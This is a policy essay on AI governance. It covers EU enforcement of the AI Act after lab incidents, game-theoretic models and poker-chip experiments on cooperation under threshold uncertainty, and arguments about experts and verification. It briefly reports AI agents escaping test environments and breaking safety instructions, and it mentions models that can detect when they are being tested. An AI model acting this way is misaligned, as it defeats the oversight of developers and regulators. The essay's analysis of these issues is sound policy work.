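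The requests also showed how little the regulator knew. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that Brussels still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report also cannot cover incidents that a developer has not noticed, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

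Whether the Act covers these incidents at all is also disputed. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. That reading is sensible, since an escaped agent can do damage whether or not anyone sells it, but a court may not accept it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. California's legislators avoided part of this problem by covering internal use in SB 53.

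Companies disagree about how far regulators should go. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for new safety laws and mandatory incident reports, while OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called for a "balance" so that rules don't slow innovation too much, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. Virkkunen told reporters there that competition was keeping companies from spending enough time on testing.

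Others think the EU relies too heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to enforce the Act fully and build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their models. Finland and Estonia want Europe to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. California's experts recommended this capacity, but the state's legislators left it out.

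By late November 2026 the Commission had not announced any fine over the incidents or any alert from the panel. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and discussed where to begin its work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Bengio is also a member of this panel, so an alert from it would not be fully independent of the international reports, but it would go to an office that can demand a company's records.

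## Why governments that accept the same facts commit to different things

At the 2025 Paris summit, the United States and Britain did not dispute any finding of the International AI Safety Report, but neither signed the summit's statement. In November 2026, Britain signed a text on loss of control over AI, but the United States again did not. Governments that accept the same facts may still disagree about values or who should bear the burden of acting.

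Scientists can help most to resolve disagreements over facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the UN Scientific Panel disagree on whether better security will be enough to contain AI agents, and further tests could show which view is closer to the truth.

What a government does with the facts depends on its values. Suppose two ministers both accept that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. One thinks faster medical research justifies the risk, and the other would not accept that risk for any benefit. A report can describe the risks and benefits, but it can't establish which minister is right.

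Even governments that agree on the facts and share the same values can face different costs. A limit on frontier AI would cost the United States, home to most of the leading developers, far more than it would cost Norway or Barbados. Economists can estimate that cost for a report, but an estimate doesn't shift any of it to other countries.

Most disputes combine factual claims, values and interests. When JD Vance argued in Paris that heavy regulation could kill a growing industry, he made a factual claim about the effects of regulation, expressed a preference for growth over caution, and defended the companies that would bear the costs. Bengio's International AI Safety Report could have helped only with the factual claim, but it did not cover the effects of regulation.

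### A game with ten states

Governments that agree on the facts, share the same values and would split the burden equally may still fail to act, because each would rather leave it to the others. A simple game shows when this happens. Ten identical states each decide whether to hold back from some dangerous use of AI. A state that holds back loses 1 point. If too few hold back, a disaster takes 5 points from every state, including those that held back.

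Suppose everyone knows that eight states are enough to prevent the disaster, and seven have already joined. If an eighth joins, it pays 1 and saves 5, so it gains 4. None of the eight then has a reason to leave, because leaving would bring on the disaster. The economist Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

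Cooperation can still fail. A state that expects only three others to join would lose 1 and gain nothing by joining, so it stays out. If all ten expect too few others to join, none of them does. They also have to agree on which two may carry on as before. But all ten prefer safety to disaster, so they have a good chance of solving these problems by talking.

Now suppose nobody knows how many states must hold back, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each state that holds back cuts the risk by a tenth, which is worth 0.5 to that state. But it loses 1 by holding back, so it does better not to, however many others do. All ten states reason this way, and each loses 5. If all ten had held back, each would have lost only 1. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, although all would gain if everyone cooperated.

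Uncertainty about the size of the loss harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about how many states must act. If eight states are known to be enough to prevent a disaster that would cost each state either 2 or 8, with equal probability, the eighth state pays 1 to avoid an average loss of 5. It benefits from paying even if the loss would have been only 2.

Scientists would not have to find the exact number, either. If *n* numbers are equally likely, each state that joins within that range gains 5/*n* from its own restraint, so joining is worthwhile as long as *n* is less than 5. For example, if scientists can narrow the number to seven, eight, nine or ten, the seventh, eighth, ninth and tenth states to join each cut the risk by 25 percentage points, which is worth 1.25 to each of them.

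### Experiments with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested a similar game on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten and did not know that the game was about the climate. Each group had to buy enough poker chips to avoid a loss of €15 per player. Each player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought also earned each member of the group 5 cents. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

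The researchers ran four versions, with ten groups in each. When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each, eight groups avoided the disaster. In both groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When players knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. In the third version, a computerised wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips, and no group avoided the disaster. None did in the fourth version either, where both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

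The incentives were like those in the ten-state game. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip cut the risk by one percentage point. A chip in that range cost €1 but was worth only 20 cents to its buyer, 15 cents from the lower risk and the 5 cents that every chip earned. Groups bought about 77 chips on average when the threshold was uncertain, compared with about 151 when they knew the threshold.

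When the threshold was uncertain, the players also proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but 82% of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they made proposals mainly to get others to contribute. A government could sign a strongly worded declaration for the same reason.

In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They kept the average threshold at 150 chips and varied the range around it. Every chip earned its buyer 5 cents anyway, so an expensive one was worth buying only if it cut the expected loss by at least 95 cents. A loss of €15 divided by 95 cents is about 15.8, so the theory predicts that groups can cooperate if the range is narrower than about 16 chips and will fail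 if it is wider.

| Range of possible thresholds | Groups that avoided disaster, out of ten | Players who bought what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain, the other 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0, though one group cut the risk to 93% | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted. However, the results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so the two papers may share those groups and should not count as independent confirmation. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about a climate threshold would have to fall to nearly zero for cooperation to succeed, which he considers impossible. The 2014 results are slightly more hopeful, because some groups succeeded despite a small range of uncertainty.

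A newer experiment at the University of Western Australia found a weaker effect. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 40 groups of six play over ten rounds, so players could respond to what others had paid. Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster on average, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it lay within a very wide range.

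Halfway through, the researchers told some of the other groups that the threshold lay within 10% of its average value. These groups paid significantly more in the later rounds than groups without a warning. Their probability of avoiding disaster was 61%, compared with 42% without a warning, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference could be due to chance. A warning that the threshold lay within 30% of the average made no clear difference. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $22 per player needed to be completely safe. Most paid about $20 per player, which gave them roughly even odds of avoiding disaster.

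### From students to states

Students playing for a few euros are a poor model of governments. They had no voters or companies to answer to, and in Magdeburg they played only once for money. Governments meet for decades and can reward or punish each other. The Australian results suggest that repeated contact makes failure less certain. The players were also equally rich, stood to lose the same amount, and knew the exact odds, whereas nobody knows the odds for AI.

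Groups can cooperate despite inequality. In an earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made half the players in each group pay the maximum in the first three rounds and the other half pay nothing. The players who had paid nothing were left richer, but they went on paying less than the others. When the groups could exchange pledges, the richer players signalled that they would make up for their late start, and groups avoided disaster much more often.

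A more basic difference is that in the game, eight careful states make up for two careless ones, whereas a single AI developer that releases a dangerous model might do the damage alone. Every country with a frontier developer may therefore have to take part in an agreement. That group would be small, which makes negotiation easier, but any one member could make the agreement fail.

The loss from restraint also depends on what rivals do. A state that holds back while a rival goes ahead may lose a commercial or military lead, so its loss could be far greater than 1. The loss should be smaller if the rival holds back too.

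The experiments suggest only that people who all accept that a danger is real and severe may still fail to cooperate if they don't know where it begins. They don't establish how precise that knowledge would have to be for AI.

### Experts who change what governments want

The political scientist Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, that governments often don't know their own interests on technical subjects until someone explains the problem to them. For example, a finance ministry might think of AI only as a source of growth until its advisers point out that a fault in one model could disrupt several banks at once. The ministry would then see that it also has an interest in safety.

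Haas calls a network of recognised experts an epistemic community when its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Uncertain officials ask these experts for advice and give them responsibilities, and some of the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats. From there they can influence how several governments define the problem, which makes those governments more likely to want compatible things.

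Haas tested the idea on the ozone treaties in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews. He found that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced the timing and strictness of CFC limits. Their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation other governments and companies faced.

Britain's behaviour is a useful check on this account. In 1987 it was holding back the European Community, whose negotiating committee could support stricter limits only because Britain was not on it. A British scientific review group then published two reports on ozone, and in March 1989 all twelve members, including Britain, announced that they would ban the chemicals. Britain had changed its recorded position after receiving scientific advice, as Haas would predict. But DuPont had announced a year earlier that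 it would stop making CFCs, so the market had also changed for British manufacturers. It is therefore unclear whether the scientific advice changed what Britain wanted or whether agreeing to a ban would simply cost it less than before.

Haas accepts that how far governments follow experts depends strongly on how power is distributed among states. Another study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, suggests that expert agreement mattered only on subjects that politicians were not fighting over.

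The people who write AI assessments look like an epistemic community in some respects, and several of them have carried ideas from one text to the next. They probably share enough beliefs to meet Haas's definition on questions such as how to test a model, but not on loss of control, because they disagree about how likely it is and what would cause it. A government that asks two of them for advice on loss of control may therefore hear two different accounts of where its interests lie.

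### When more science prolongs a dispute

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that research often intensifies political disputes instead of settling them. Research on a complicated problem produces so many sound findings that each side can pick those that support what it already wanted, without anyone lying or doing bad science. He calls this an "excess of objectivity".

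The division of science into disciplines makes disagreement worse. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, plant geneticists tended to see the benefits they had designed, while ecologists tended to see unintended side effects, and both groups had evidence. The same could easily happen with AI if a government hears from an economist who measures productivity and a security researcher who studies how agents fail.

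Research can also increase uncertainty. Years of studies at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for American nuclear waste, estimated that 0.1 to 1 millimetre of water seeped through the rock each year. After engineers dug a tunnel and took samples, outside experts estimated 1 to 30 millimetres. The government still moved ahead with the site in 2002, because politicians who favoured it had gained power.

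Sarewitz therefore wants politicians to argue openly about values and agree on some goals before they ask scientists for help. He also suggests a "quiet period" in heated disputes, when anyone who makes a scientific claim in public would have to declare their values and interests.

The climate record supports part of his argument. The United States refused to welcome the IPCC's 1.5 °C report at Katowice, then accepted the report's unchanged main figure at Glasgow in 2021, under a different president. The research was still useful, because delegates at Glasgow needed a number and scientists had already supplied one.

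The claim that science makes disputes worse is harder to prove. In *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), a commentary in Slate, Sarewitz observes that the American dispute over global warming was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of publicly funded research. The dispute may have grown more bitter because costly measures were getting closer, rather than because scientists had published more. Sarewitz admits that the Montreal Protocol looks like a counterexample. He replies that a single group of chemicals was to blame for ozone loss, that diplomats were ready to act before scientists had settled the main questions, and that DuPont had alternatives. The reply is fair, but it suggests that science does help when a problem has a clear cause and an affordable remedy.

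Haas and Sarewitz may each be right, but about different governments. Experts influence officials most when the officials haven't yet worked out what they want. In 2023 many governments had hardly formed a view of frontier AI. The United States now treats it as a matter of strategic competition, and a new report is unlikely to change that. A country that has no frontier developer and is still deciding what to ask of foreign developers will probably learn more from the report.

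### No agreed danger line for AI

Current AI assessments establish trends, such as how fast the tasks that agents can complete are getting longer, and hazards, such as agents that break safety instructions. Neither Bengio's team nor the UN panel has identified a level of capability at which disaster becomes likely, and governments still have not named the thresholds they planned in Seoul. European and Californian law and companies' safety frameworks do set thresholds, but these trigger extra duties or safeguards and do not mark an agreed point at which disaster begins.

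This is close to the case in the ten-state game where nobody joins. More evidence that a disaster would be terrible may then change little, because uncertainty about the size of the loss is not what keeps states out. This could help explain why governments wrote of "catastrophic" harm in 2023 but promised so little.

This explanation has limits. If each state stood to lose 20 in the disaster instead of 5, cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth 2, and joining would be the better choice even with the number of states unknown. A government that expected AI to threaten its survival should therefore hold back despite the uncertainty. The leading AI powers have not held back, which suggests that they think such a disaster unlikely or that they fear falling behind a rival more. In the game, everyone also believes that a danger line exists, but some governments may not.

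States also differ in what they would give up. A limit on frontier models would mostly restrict the United States and China, which have most of the computing power. Many of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration have no such models, but they might lose cheap access to foreign ones.

Suppose restraint costs one of the ten states 6 instead of 1. Even if everyone knows eight are enough, this state will not be the eighth to join, because it would lose 6 to avoid losing 5. If no other state can take its place, the other nine could cover the difference of 1 by paying just over 0.11 each, and they would still be much better off than in a disaster. The fund for developing countries under the ozone treaty worked this way. Paying the United States to slow down would be much harder, since money cannot easily replace a military advantage.

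### Findings that would change the incentives

The most valuable finding would be a narrower estimate of where the danger begins. Researchers might show, for example, that agents above a certain score on an agreed test regularly break out of a secured environment, and that agents below it almost never do. Governments would then know what to avoid, and roughly when they would reach it. The experiments suggest that the estimate would have to be quite precise, which would be hard to achieve with a model that can detect when it is being tested. Locating the threshold could also be dangerous, as Hurlstone and colleagues point out for the climate, because the best way to do it is to get closer, and by then it may be too late to stop.

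Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set the threshold because only a scientific one would be credible. Politicians can also choose a threshold themselves, as California and the EU did for computing power. But crossing a threshold that politicians chose has no automatic consequence, so a government would need some other reason to respect it.

Evidence that safeguards require little sacrifice might work better, and no one would have to find the danger line. In the game with an unknown number, restraint is worth 0.5 to each state, so a state benefits from restraint if it gives up less than that. If independent tests showed that a safeguard blocked most attacks while hardly slowing a model down, a government could require it without giving up much. Affordable substitutes for CFCs likewise let governments accept the ozone treaty without giving up much.

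Evidence of harm at home also changes the calculation. Suppose a state learns that its own restraint would prevent losses of 0.6 from domestic accidents, whatever other states do. Adding the 0.5 from the lower risk of disaster brings the state's benefit from restraint to 1.1, more than the 1 it gives up. Incident reports could supply this evidence, particularly if they record the losses from each accident and who bore them.

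Verification becomes important once states have made promises. In the earlier game, where eight states are enough, the eighth state's decision depends on how likely the other seven are to keep their promises to hold back. If each keeps its word with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, all seven do so about 48% of the time. The eighth state's restraint is then worth about 2.4 to it, so it should join. If the probability is only 75%, all seven keep their word about 13% of the time, and the eighth state's restraint is worth less than 0.7 to it, so it stays out. The break-even point is just below 80%. Inspectors must be able to raise confidence in each promise above that level, but they can do so without being infallible.

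Inspectors would have to check different things depending on what governments promised. They could monitor a limit on training computation by counting chips and examining usage records, because training a frontier model currently takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide. These checks would miss improvements that developers make after training. To check a limit on capabilities, inspectors would need access to the models themselves, which rival governments would resist for fear of espionage. Those governments might accept joint testing on the developer's premises if the method were agreed in advance and only the result left the building. Researchers would first have to show that such a test is hard to cheat.

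Barrett and Dannenberg, like Hurlstone's team, conclude that negotiators should design treaties that penalize countries for staying out, rather than rely on better science alone. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. In the ten-state game, a penalty of more than 0.5 for staying out makes joining worthwhile even if nobody knows how many states must hold back. President Macron's idea of tying market access to agreed principles could become such a penalty if enough large buyers adopted it. Scientists would still have to provide a test that shows who complies, because customs officials can't tell whether a model is safe by looking at it.
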